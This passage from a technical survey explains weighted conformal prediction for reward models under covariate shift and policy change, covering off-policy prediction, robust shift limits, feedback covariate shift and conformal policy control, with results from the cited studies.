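|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Exact weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights estimated by logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights estimated by random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted test inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from the shifted set, its weight is c/(1 − c). This requires inputs from the new distribution but no labels. Logistic regression had an advantage because it assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, which was true here. The random forests gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases, so the researchers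 limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Errors in estimated weights can do much more harm than they did in this five-input problem.

With exact weights, coverage varied more between trials than it did without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size. The spread in coverage was almost identical, so the loss of effective sample size explained it. In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with 1,000 splits and 80% intervals, using a version that predicts a whole distribution for the label. Coverage again fell under the shift and recovered with weights, and the effective sample size again explained the spread. A developer could read a lower bound at any confidence level from a whole distribution,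 but Jonkers and colleagues only conjectured, with support from simulations, that the distribution is valid under covariate shift.

The unweighted intervals had the same lengths on both test sets, since neither the model nor the calibration data had changed. Intervals with exact weights were longer than unweighted ones from a calibration set of the same effective size. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute the extra length to the regression model, which they had fitted to unshifted data and which was less accurate on the shifted data. Reweighting corrects the intervals but does not improve the predictions at their centres. Lengths varied more with random-forest weights than with logistic-regression weights, and in some trials the random-forest intervals were much longer. All these comparisons use the median length in each trial, which stays finite even if nearly half the intervals are infinite.

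On the test set without a shift, where weighting is unnecessary, logistic-regression weights gave almost the same coverage and interval lengths as no weights, and random-forest weights made both slightly more variable.

### The reward a new policy will earn

The intervals so far are for the label of a given output. For example, if the agent has offered a credit, the interval should contain the expert's score for that episode. A manager deciding whether to deploy the new policy may instead want an interval for the score the policy will earn on a customer's request, whatever it decides to do. This second kind of interval has to allow for variation in the policy's choice as well as in the expert's judgement. Because it is the same for every output to a given request, it cannot be used to compare those outputs, so training on predicted rewards requires the first kind.

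Taufiq and colleagues' method, conformal off-policy prediction, produces the second kind for contextual bandits, which are tasks where a policy sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The interval depends only on the situation x. A policy change alters the distribution of labels in a given situation, because the policy now acts differently. This is not a covariate shift, but weighted exchangeability still applies if the weight is

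w(x, y) = probability of label y in situation x under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the reference policy.

Suppose experts give refunds for late parcels a score of 8 in 90% of cases and 4 in the rest, and give credits a score of 8 in 20% of cases and 4 in the rest. The reference policy gives credits in 10% of episodes, so 17% of its episodes score 4. The new policy gives credits in 50% of episodes, so 45% of its episodes score 4. An episode that scores 4 therefore has a weight of 45/17, or 2.65, and one that scores 8 has a weight of 55/83, or 0.66, whether the agent gave a refund or a credit.

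The weights w(x, y) are less extreme than the policy ratios of 5 and 5/9 because, as Taufiq and colleagues show, each is the average policy ratio among the reference policy's episodes with that situation and label. In this example, 50 calibration labels have an effective size of about 32 under these weights, compared with 18 under the policy ratios. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) uses the same kind of averaging to estimate a new policy's mean reward with less variance.

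But the weight now depends on the label, so there is no single half-width for a new situation. The developer has to test a grid of candidate labels and keep each one whose nonconformity score is below the quantile computed with that label's weight. The developer also has to know how likely each label is for each action, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn. In their experiments, Taufiq and colleagues estimated these probabilities and the reference policy with neural networks. They also suggest training a network to predict the policy ratio from the situation and the label, which would avoid modelling the label probabilities, but they leave this for future work.

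In the four-action task where unweighted coverage had fallen, each policy treats one action differently from the other three. The reference policy chose that action 10% of the time, and the new policies chose it 10%, 40% or 70% of the time. The averages over ten runs, against the target of 90%, were:

| Method | Coverage at 10%, 40%, 70% | Average length at 10%, 40%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.90, 0.87, 0.85 | 9.00, 9.00, 9.00 |
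| Exact weights | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 8.91, 9.25, 9.59 |
| Estimated weights | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | 9.08, 9.48, 9.97 |
| Intervals taken directly from the label model | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 | 8.78, 8.94, 8.33 |
| One interval for all situations, from weighted labels | 0.89, 0.91, 0.94 | 24.14, 32.96, 43.12 |
| Separate intervals for each action, combined | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 10.66, 11.04, 11.40 |

At the largest shift, exact weights restored the five lost percentage points of coverage with intervals only about 7% longer than the unweighted ones. The method in the fourth row uses the same label model as the estimated weights but has no conformal step, and it lost coverage as the difference between the policies grew. Coverage in the last row is too high because that method does not account for how often the new policy takes each action.

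Overlap between the policies was good in that task. In another simulation, the reference policy drew a numeric action from a normal distribution. When the new policy's average action was one standard deviation higher, unweighted coverage was 0.82, and at two standard deviations it was 0.60. Exact weights raised coverage to 0.91 and 0.96, but the average interval length rose from 4.70 without weights to 5.87 and 7.57. With estimated weights, coverage fell below the target once the two policies rarely took similar actions, because the weight estimates became poor.

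Weighting kept coverage between 0.89 and 0.91 on the Microsoft website recommendations, where unweighted coverage had risen as the new policy chose the classifier's favourite less often. In six further tasks, built from classification datasets, the policy picks a class and earns 1 if it is right. There, unweighted coverage instead fell when the new policy chose the classifier's favourite less often. The reference policy chose the favourite half the time. Unweighted coverage was 0.81 to 0.88 for a new policy that chose it 5% of the time and 0.92 to 0.99 for one that chose it 95% of the time. Weighted coverage stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 throughout. So a developer can't assume that coverage will move in a particular direction when a policy starts to favour highly rated outputs.

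Weighting restores coverage only on average over the new policy's episodes. In a test on 5,000 website recommendations, 78% of which had the top relevance label, 4, overall coverage was 89.6%. Coverage was 95% for label 4 but only 70%, 53%, 77% and 85% for labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sets were least reliable for the recommendations users found least relevant, which a cautious developer most wants to catch. Calibrating separately for each label raised coverage to at least 96% for labels 0 to 3 and to 94.1% overall.

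Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, discard data instead of weighting it, which avoids modelling the label probabilities. If the policy ratio w never exceeds B, they keep each labelled episode with probability w/B. The remaining episodes are an exact random sample from the new policy, so an ordinary conformal method works on them. In the refund example B is 5, so the developer keeps every credit and one refund in nine, or about 10 of the 50 episodes.

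This is fewer than the effective sample size of 18, but the method can give a stronger guarantee that holds for the calibration set in hand. Taufiq and colleagues had left open whether such a guarantee was possible for changed policies. For 90% coverage with 90% confidence, a finite interval requires at least 22 remaining episodes, because 0.9²² is just below 0.1. The method keeps one episode in B on average, so with B = 5 it needs about 110 labelled episodes. If a 500-token reply can have a ratio of 145, as in the earlier example, B must be at least 145, and on average fewer than one of the 50 episodes would remain.

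## What can be guaranteed when the policy ratio is unstable or unknown?

Weighted conformal prediction works best when the policy ratios vary little and the developer knows them exactly. Over a long episode the ratios vary enormously, and a developer without the reference policy's probabilities has to estimate them. Some guarantees still hold in both cases, but each requires a further assumption.

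### Ratios multiply over an episode

The ratio for an episode is the product of the ratios for its steps. Suppose that at each step the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses one of them about 66% of the time. The step's ratio is then 1.32 for the favoured action and 0.68 for the other. Its second moment, the average of its square under the reference policy, is 1.1. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply, and fifty steps give 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by this second moment, so 500 labelled episodes have an effective sample size of about four.

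Nearly all the weight falls on a few episodes. In this example, the median episode from the reference policy has a ratio of 0.07, but about one in 300 has a ratio of 50 or more. Long replies have the same problem, because a reply's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios.

### Intervals for a policy's return

Most work on long episodes concerns a policy's return, the total reward it earns from a given starting situation, not the score of one particular episode. Like Taufiq and colleagues' intervals for single actions, intervals for the return are useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but they can't rank two episodes that began with the same request.

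*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects labelled episodes that together resemble a sample from the new policy. For each episode, the method computes the policy ratio of every available action and draws one action at random, with probabilities proportional to the ratios. It keeps the episode if the drawn action is the one the agent took. In the refund example, the ratios are 5 for a credit and 5/9 for a refund, so the draw is a credit 90% of the time. The method therefore keeps 90% of the credits and 10% of the refunds. From a set of 50 episodes, that is 4.5 of each on average, which matches the new policy's mix. Drawing the action from the new policy instead would keep half of each and leave credits at 10% of the selected episodes.

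The chance of keeping an episode can differ between situations, and the method corrects for this with weighted conformal prediction. Coverage is exact if the developer knows the reference policy's probabilities. If not, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. The method also assumes a fixed list of actions, no unmeasured confounding, and a reference policy that gives every action at least some minimum probability in every situation. Unlike Taufiq and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a model of how likely each label is for each action. On their four-action task, a wrong label model harmed the coverage of their method but not of this one.

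When an episode contains several decisions, the drawn action has to match the recorded one at every step. With two equally likely actions, half the remaining episodes are kept at each step whatever the new policy is, so five steps leave one episode in 32. To reduce this loss, Zhang and colleagues either keep every episode and weight it by its chance of being kept, or repeat the draw up to 100 times and combine the resulting intervals. In simulations with 2,000 episodes of one to five decisions, these methods generally reached the 90% target, though the researchers expect them to be inefficient for longer episodes. They also tested the methods on data from a short-video company's experiment with pop-ups that recommend its search function. The intervals from four versions of the methods covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of users' search frequencies, but this task involves only one decision per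 user.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses all the episodes and smooths the weights. The weight for a starting state and a return is the average product of ratios among reference episodes with that start and return. This extends Taufiq and colleagues' weights from single actions to whole episodes. The average varies less than the individual products, but the developer has to learn it from those same products, for example by fitting a neural network to them by regression. When episodes are long, almost all the products are close to zero and a few are huge, so the network tends to output zero.

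Averaging past episodes directly also becomes hard. Suppose there are ten actions, and the reference policy acts at random 40% of the time and takes the best action otherwise. If the new policy acts at random 50% of the time, the policy ratio is at most 1.25 for one step but can reach about 7,500 over 40 steps. The paper's sufficient condition for estimating every weight to within 0.1 would then require billions of episodes for each combination of start and return.

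Foffano and colleagues tested the averaging method on a simulated stock-control task with 20 or 40 rounds. The reference policy acted at random 40% of the time, and the new policies between 15% and 65% of the time. With 20 rounds, intervals with the same correction at both ends kept 90% coverage but became long as the policies diverged. Computing a separate correction for each end gave better coverage with shorter intervals, because the interval could shift towards the new policy's returns instead of only widening. A comparison method without a conformal step quickly lost coverage as the policies diverged, especially with 40 rounds.

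A third approach avoids long products of action ratios by using only the first few observed rewards. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, study returns in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. They add up the first k observed rewards and replace the rest with a random draw from a learned distribution of future returns. The weight of this pseudo-return contains only k action ratios and a correction for the segment's starting state. With a second moment of 1.1 per step, the product of the action ratios for k = 2 has a second moment of 1.21, instead of 117 for the full episode. The method then draws calibration segments with probability proportional to their weights, applies ordinary conformal prediction, and combines the intervals from many such draws.

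The guarantee is that, asymptotically, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most half the average absolute error in the weights plus √(2LγᵏW). Here L is the highest density of the true return distribution, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the true and learned distributions, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. A larger k reduces the square-root term but makes the weights harder to estimate.

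Gan and colleagues tried different values of k on a task with two states, γ = 0.8 and a target of 90%:

| Observed rewards (k) | Coverage, same policy | Average length, same policy | Coverage, changed policy | Average length, changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 7.78 | 0.87 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 8.24 | 0.91 | 8.13 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 8.56 | 0.92 | 8.47 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 9.00 | 0.93 | 8.90 |
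| 8 | 0.94 | 9.50 | 0.94 | 9.26 |

They recommend k = 2 or 3, but the policy change was mild. The chance of switching state went from 0.4 to 0.5 in one state and from 0.8 to 0.7 in the other, so the ratio at each step had a second moment of about 1.05. In a comparison over 20 steps, the method had better coverage and shorter intervals than Foffano and colleagues' method. But the weights in that comparison were learned by regression, which Foffano and colleagues had found difficult, instead of by the averaging they used in their own tests.

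The theoretical bound is much looser than these results. If returns are normal with a standard deviation of 2.5 and W is 0.5, the second term allows a coverage loss of 32 percentage points at k = 2, and this allowed loss doesn't fall below 5 points until k = 19.

Truncation also depends on having rewards throughout the episode, but experts score a refund episode only once, at the end. A segment that stops earlier has no expert label, so its pseudo-return comes entirely from the learned distribution, and calibrating on it would compare the model with itself.

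### Estimated ratios

A developer can't compute the ratio for any reply if the reference policy is available only through a service that doesn't report probabilities, or if human staff handled the calibration requests. The classifier method from the airfoil experiment can still estimate the weights, but errors in those estimates can reduce coverage.

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved a simple bound on this loss. If w is the true weight and ŵ the estimated one, both scaled to average 1 under the reference policy, then

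coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ × average of |ŵ − w| under the reference policy.

The estimated weights ŵ are exactly right for the distribution obtained by multiplying the reference distribution by ŵ, so coverage under that distribution is at least 1 − α. Its total variation distance from the real distribution is half the average of |ŵ − w|. A miss can be more likely under the real distribution by at most this distance, so coverage there is at least 1 − α minus the distance. The loss from weight errors has the same form in the guarantees of Foffano and colleagues and of Gan and colleagues.

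Suppose the classifier estimates that the new refund agent gives credits in 40% of episodes, when the true figure is 50%. The estimated weights are then 4 for episodes with a credit and 2/3 for episodes without one, instead of 5 and 5/9. Half the average absolute error in the weights is 0.1, so a nominal 90% interval has at least 80% coverage.

The bound also shows how much coverage could fall from capping large weights, a common way to avoid infinite intervals. In the closing-sentence example, capping the weight of 500 at 50 and rescaling would treat the sentence as if it appeared in 9% of the new episodes instead of half. Coverage could then fall by up to 41 points.

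Lei and Candès also showed that the method is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data, coverage approaches 1 − α or higher if either the weights or the model's predicted quantiles are accurate. Accurate quantiles need almost no conformal correction, so wrong weights do little harm. This protects a reward model against wrong weights only if its quantiles are accurate on the outputs that the new policy tends to produce.

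One test of the method used simulated medical-style data. It predicted how patients would respond to a treatment, using data from those who had received it, and estimated the weights from a model of who gets treated. With 1,000 patients and up to 100 variables, coverage was almost exactly the 95% target. In the easier settings, the best version's intervals were nearly as short as the ideal average length of 3.92. But every patient had between a 25% and a 50% chance of treatment, so the largest true weight was at most twice the smallest. Ratios between two language-model policies can vary far more.

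Like the original guarantee, the bound applies to average coverage. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) instead targets coverage at or near one chosen input. It weights the calibration examples by their closeness to that input, so it doesn't need a model of who gets treated.

### Weighting by the similarity of prompts

Classifiers struggle to estimate ratios directly from text because there are so many possible texts and so few examples. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. It then uses the classifier method to estimate the weights from these embeddings. This approach, called DS-CP, requires a batch of new prompts but no labels for them.

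A new prompt unlike any in the calibration set can still have a very large weight and therefore an infinite interval. DS-CP replaces the new prompt's weight with a fixed number λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration set, so all new prompts have the same threshold. That threshold is still infinite, and therefore uninformative, if λ is more than a fraction α of the total weight. Lin and colleagues relate this fraction to the effective sample size, and their inequalities imply that a 90% threshold is always infinite when the effective sample size is below 9 and always finite when it is at least 81. Between those values, it depends on the size of the largest weight.

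Replacing the weight changes the guarantee. If the nonconformity scores of a calibration example and the new example have the same distribution and are independent of the rest, swapping them does not change the joint distribution of the scores. Otherwise, the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap measures the change. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus the weighted average of these distances, provided λ is at least as large as every calibration weight. They also show that the loss of coverage is small if highly weighted prompts are close to the new prompt and the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the embedding. The guarantee therefore relies on prompts with similar embeddings having similar errors, which cannot be confirmed from the prompts alone.

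DS-CP was tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, with 16 open language models, including several from the Llama-2 family. Each of 272 ordered pairs of subjects used one subject for calibration and the other for testing, with a target coverage of 90%. With every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target for some pairs, and for several models its median coverage was below 90%. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 models, with the largest improvement where ordinary coverage was worst, but it made the answer sets modestly larger and some pairs still fell short. Lowering λ below the default made the sets smaller but left more pairs under the target when the subjects differed a lot.

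These experiments change the questions, not the policy. If the refund agent learns to write differently while customers' requests stay the same, weights based only on prompts won't change. To capture the change, a developer would have to embed the whole episode. Even then, a false claim to have checked an order could have the same embedding as a true one.

### Assuming only a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one and calibrates for the worst case within that limit, so it doesn't need a weight for each example. If the limit applies to the distribution of nonconformity scores, the method can also allow for changes in the experts' standards, which policy ratios leave out.

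The simplest limit is a cap B on the ratio. Miscoverage is then at most B times its value under the reference policy, so the developer calibrates at a miss rate of α/B to keep it within α. A finite interval at that rate needs at least B/α − 1 labels. In the refund example, B is 5 and the calibration miss rate is 2%, so 49 labels are enough. With the 50 available, every interval uses the largest calibration error, for refunds as well as credits. For best-of-16 selection, B is 16, so 90% coverage requires calibrating at 0.625%, which needs at least 159 labels. The 500-token reply whose ratio could reach 145 would need at least 1,449 labels for the same coverage.

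The cap may be too strict if a few outputs have very large ratios but are rare even under the new policy. An f-divergence instead limits the average of a convex function f of the ratio. The KL divergence is one example. The chi-squared divergence, which is the second moment minus 1, is another. Both become smaller or stay the same when one looks only at whether an interval missed. A limit ρ on the whole distribution therefore also applies to the miss rate. The developer finds the level β at which the worst possible miss rate under the new policy is exactly α, and calibrates at β. For a KL limit, β solves

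α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) = ρ,

and for a chi-squared limit it solves β + √(ρβ(1 − β)) = α. In both cases β is the solution below α. For 90% coverage, the requirements are:

| Assumed limit | Calibrate at a miss rate of | Labels for a finite interval |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10% | 9 |
| Ratio at most 16 | 0.625% | 159 |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 nats | 1.7% | 60 |
| KL divergence at most 0.25 nats | 0.33% | 305 |
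| KL divergence at most 0.5 nats | 0.026% | about 3,800 |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 0.00018% | about 570,000 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 (one step of the 50-step example) | 3.9% | 25 |
| Chi-squared at most 116 (all 50 steps) | 0.0086% | about 11,700 |

The miss rate usually rises less than it would in the worst case. A divergence of 0.25 nats could raise a 10% miss rate to about 36%, but in the earlier example with normal errors, the rate rose only to 22%.

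Ratios and f-divergences cannot handle errors that never occurred under the reference policy. If experts become one point stricter, some overestimates may be larger than any in the old distribution, and then no finite cap on the ratio holds. A Wasserstein limit allows for this because it measures how far the errors move. Suppose that moving each error by an average of at most ε points can turn the old distribution into the new one. Then at most a share ε/t of the errors move by more than t points, so the developer can calibrate at α − ε/t and add t to the half-width. If α is 10%, ε is 0.05 and t is 1, the developer calibrates at 5%, and with 50 labels the half-width is the 49th smallest error plus one point.

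We can also keep the half-width unchanged and convert the Wasserstein limit into a limit on the change in the miss rate. Gan and colleagues do this in their proof, using a result that bounds the change by √(2Lε) when one of the two distributions has a density of at most L. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If L is 0.5 per point, an average movement of 0.01 points allows the miss rate to rise by 10 percentage points, which is equal to α.

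A developer who has labels from several policies can give more weight to the recent ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues analysed this in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), whose theorem Lin and colleagues later extended to weights estimated from prompts. The developer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, and the new example has weight 1. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee is

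coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is example i's share of the total weight, Z is the whole dataset including the new example, Zⁱ is the dataset after swapping example i with the new one, and TV is the total variation distance. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, every distance is zero for exchangeable data, so unequal weights then cost no coverage.

For independent examples, each swap distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two examples. If experts labelled 50 episodes from each of three successive policies, at distances of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 from the current one, equal weights would give a bound of 33 percentage points on lost coverage. Weighting the three batches by 0.1, 0.3 and 1 would reduce the bound to 18 points, with an effective sample size of 89. Using only the newest batch would reduce it to 10 points but leave 50 labels. If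 all the labels come from one reference policy, every example is equally far from the new one, so there is no reason to weight some more than others.

### Why calibration data cannot confirm the limit

All these guarantees hold if the assumed limit is correct, but the calibration data contain no labels from the new policy. Suppose again that the calibration set contains no example of the rare closing sentence. The new policy writes that sentence in 1.6% of episodes if the ratio is 16, and in 50% if the ratio is 500. The calibration errors and the interval are the same in both cases.

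If the developer can compute the ratios for samples from the new policy, a single ratio above B disproves the cap, but a larger ratio could still exist elsewhere even if every sampled ratio is below B. Limits on the scores are even harder to check, because computing the new scores requires experts' labels. Lin and colleagues note that the distances in the fixed-weight bound also can't be estimated without the correct answers for the new data. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* acknowledges that anyone using the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small.

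Best-of-N selection is an exception, because its definition caps the ratio at N. A developer can also enforce a cap B on the ratio by restricting the policy. Even then, the cap limits only changes in which outputs the policy chooses, and detecting a change in how experts score the same output requires new labels.

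## What if the calibration data also influence the policy?

The guarantees so far assume that the new policy was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration labels. Whether that is true depends on how the refund agent's developer uses the 250 labels. If the developer trains the reward model on 200 of them and uses the other 50 only to measure its errors, the ordinary weights are valid. If the developer uses all 250 for both training and calibration, the weights have to change. If the developer compares the intervals of several policies and deploys the policy that looks best, intervals that are valid for each policy separately may not be valid for the chosen one.

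### Keeping the calibration labels separate

A policy trained on predicted rewards depends on the reward model's training labels, because those labels shaped the predictions. This is not a problem if the calibration labels are not used in training. Conditional on the 200 training labels, the new policy is then independent of the 50 calibration episodes, which are still an independent sample from the reference policy. The shift is therefore an ordinary covariate shift, no matter how many times the policy has been updated.

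The policy can still depend indirectly on the calibration labels. For example, a developer might stop training when errors on the calibration set start to rise, or train the policy on the lower ends of intervals whose widths depend on those errors.

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested the held-out arrangement on proteins from the shell of a virus that gene therapies use to deliver DNA. They had measured fitness values for about 8.6 million variants, where fitness means the ability to package the genetic payload. They held out a million variants and trained a neural network on the rest to predict fitness. They then built distributions that favoured variants with high predicted fitness, more strongly as a parameter λ rose from 1 to 7. This λ has the same role as in the policy proportional to exp(λf).

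In each of 500 trials, they calibrated on 10,000 held-out variants, and coverage stayed very close to the 90% target at every λ. Up to λ = 4, almost no intervals were infinite and the finite ones hardly widened, although predicted fitness kept rising. At λ = 7, more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinite intervals.

### Training and calibrating on the same labels

A developer with few labels may not want to give up a fifth of them for calibration. But if the same labels are used for both training and calibration, chance variation in them affects both the policy and the measured errors. For example, if the experts happened to give high scores to the few credits in the data, the reward model overrates credits and the new policy gives more of them. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift, a covariate shift in which the new distribution of outputs depends on the labelled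 data.

Their method extends the full version of conformal prediction, which needs no held-out set. For a new output and a candidate label y, it works as follows:

1. Add the new output, with label y, to the n labelled examples.
2. Leave out each of the n + 1 examples in turn, train the model on the other n, and compute the error on the example left out.
3. Find the policy that those n examples would have produced. The weight of the example left out is its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.
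4. Keep y in the interval if the new example's error is no larger than the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 errors.

As before, the proof works out the probability that each of the n + 1 examples is the new one. If example i were the new one, the developer would have trained on all the others, and the resulting policy would have produced example i. The probability that example i is the new one is therefore proportional to its weight in step 3. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of labels and any model. The theorem requires that the order of the training examples does not affect the policy, and that the reference policy could have produced every output the new policy can.

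For example, suppose the reference policy gives credits and refunds equally often, and the new policy has an 80% chance of giving whichever has the higher average label in the data. The data contain two credits, labelled 9 and 5, and two refunds, both labelled 6, so the new policy favours credits. Suppose it gives a credit. Ordinary weights would be 1.6 for every credit and 0.4 for every refund.

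Under feedback covariate shift, the weight of the credit labelled 9 depends on the candidate label. If the candidate is 8, the other credits average 6.5, so a policy trained without the credit labelled 9 would still favour credits, and the weight is 1.6. If the candidate is 5, the other credits average only 5, so the policy would favour refunds, and the weight is 0.4. The weight is lower because the credit labelled 9 is less likely to be the new example if a policy trained without it would rarely give credits.

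The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With 250 labels and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one interval would require 251 × 11 = 2,761 reward models. If the policy comes from reinforcement learning, each would also need its own policy training run. Fannjiang and colleagues give a shortcut for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and for Gaussian processes. In both, the prediction for a left-out example is a linear function of the candidate label, so n + 1 fits (251 here) are enough. No such shortcut exists for a neural reward model, so holding out labels is the practical choice there.

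Their experiments with this method used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations in red and blue light, so the true label of any designed protein was available. In each trial, Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 randomly drawn proteins, then drew one designed protein with probability proportional to exp(λf), with λ set to 0, 2, 4 or 6. The predictions directly determined the policy, so it needed no separate training.

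For blue brightness, coverage over 2,000 trials per setting was at or above the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals narrowed with more training data and widened as λ rose. Many intervals contained the dataset's whole range of brightness at λ = 4 with 96 training proteins, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192.

They also tried the ordinary covariate-shift weights, computed from the one policy trained on all the labels. These have no guarantee under feedback covariate shift, but here they often made the intervals wider than necessary instead of losing coverage. The difference was smaller with more data, a lower λ or a more strongly penalized model. The two kinds of weight differ only in whether they account for the effect of swapping one training example, so they nearly agree when no single example affects the policy much. With a large dataset, ordinary weights can therefore be an approximation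 that takes less computation, although they aren't guaranteed to always err toward wider intervals.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

Developers often repeat the cycle. They send some of the new policy's episodes to the experts, add the labels to the data, retrain the reward model and train the next policy. Each new policy then depends on the labels given to earlier policies' episodes.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in principle handle this and any other dependence between examples, as long as their joint distribution has a density. Each example's weight is the total probability of the orders in which the data could have arrived with that example last, divided by the total probability of all orders. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α. If the data are exchangeable,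 all orders are equally likely and the weights are equal, which gives the standard method. On this view, exchangeability is needed only to make the weights easy to compute.

In general, nobody knows the joint distribution, and the number of orders grows factorially. Both problems are smaller in the cycle of policy training and labelling. The probability of a label given its output appears in every order and cancels, which leaves only the probabilities with which each policy chose its outputs, and the developer knows these. After 50 initial examples and five single-example rounds, the calculation still takes about 51 × 52 × 53 × 54 × 55, or 417 million, terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds. Keeping two rounds reduces the number of terms to about 3,000 but makes the guarantee approximate.

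They tested the approximation on the same fluorescent proteins, this time adding one designed protein to the data in each round. With ridge regression, 32 initial proteins and factors from two rounds, coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds. Standard conformal prediction and the one-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues each fell below the target in at least one round. With a neural network and separate training and calibration sets, factors from three or four rounds kept coverage on target for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinite.

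Prinster and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it wants labelled. In this test, it chose those it was least certain about. Their method kept its target coverage over 70 rounds. The comparison methods lost coverage, including adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after a miss. In a further experiment on the infinite intervals, they limited how strongly the model could favour any one query, which kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

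### Choosing a policy by its intervals

Intervals seem a natural way to decide how far to optimize. In the fluorescent-protein experiments, average predicted brightness and average interval width both rose with λ, but width rose much faster for red brightness than for blue. Fannjiang and colleagues also counted how often a designed protein's whole interval was above the true brightness of one of the two original proteins. This share kept rising up to λ = 6 for blue but fell above λ = 2 for red, even though predicted red brightness kept rising. They recommend using this kind of comparison to choose λ.

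But a λ chosen this way depends on the labels used to compute the intervals. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the existing coverage guarantees do not allow for this dependence. A developer who picks the λ with the most favourable intervals is more likely to pick one whose errors happened to be small in this dataset.

Suppose a developer sets a lower bound on the reward and considers ten policies, and the bound actually fails on 15% of each policy's outputs. An estimate from 50 equally weighted labels has a 22% chance of showing a failure rate of 10% or less. If the ten estimates were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one policy appeared to meet a 10% limit. Estimates from one calibration set are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but it can't fall below 22%.

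The simplest remedy is to split the held-out labels, choosing the policy with one half and calibrating with the other. However, reducing the calibration labels from 50 to 25 lowers the policy ratio at which a 90% interval becomes infinite from about 5.6 to about 2.8.

A developer can also fix K candidate policies in advance and calibrate each at a miss rate of α/K. The chosen policy's miss rate is then at most α, because it can't exceed the sum of the candidates' miss rates. Even without weights, 50 labels allow only five candidates at 90% coverage, because a 2% miss rate takes at least 49 labels. If a training run saves hundreds of versions of the policy, choosing among them would take thousands of labels.

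### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues instead make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method, conformal policy control, starts from a reference policy with an acceptable risk and moves towards the optimized policy only as far as the calibration data support. The risk is the average of some loss between 0 and a maximum B, such as 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for any other. If π₀ is the reference policy and π₁ the optimized one, the clipped policy gives each output a probability proportional to

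min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

When β is very small, the second term is smaller for every output, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the reference policy. When β is very large, the result is the optimized policy. Values in between limit the probability of outputs that the optimized policy strongly favours.

The method starts with the smallest β and raises it in steps. At each step it weights the calibration losses by the clipped policy's ratio to the reference policy. It also adds an imaginary new output with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and checks whether

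(w₁l₁ + … + wₙlₙ + w_max × B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α.

Here lᵢ is the loss of calibration example i and w_max is the largest possible weight. The method stops at the first β that fails this test and uses the last one that passed.

A developer could use this to keep a lower bound on the reward valid. Suppose the bound is the predicted reward minus 1.2 points, a margin fixed before looking at the calibration labels. The loss is 1 if the expert's label is below the bound and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the bound's miss rate. This approach keeps the margin fixed and limits the policy, whereas weighted conformal prediction widens the interval to account for the policy. The paper does not test this loss.

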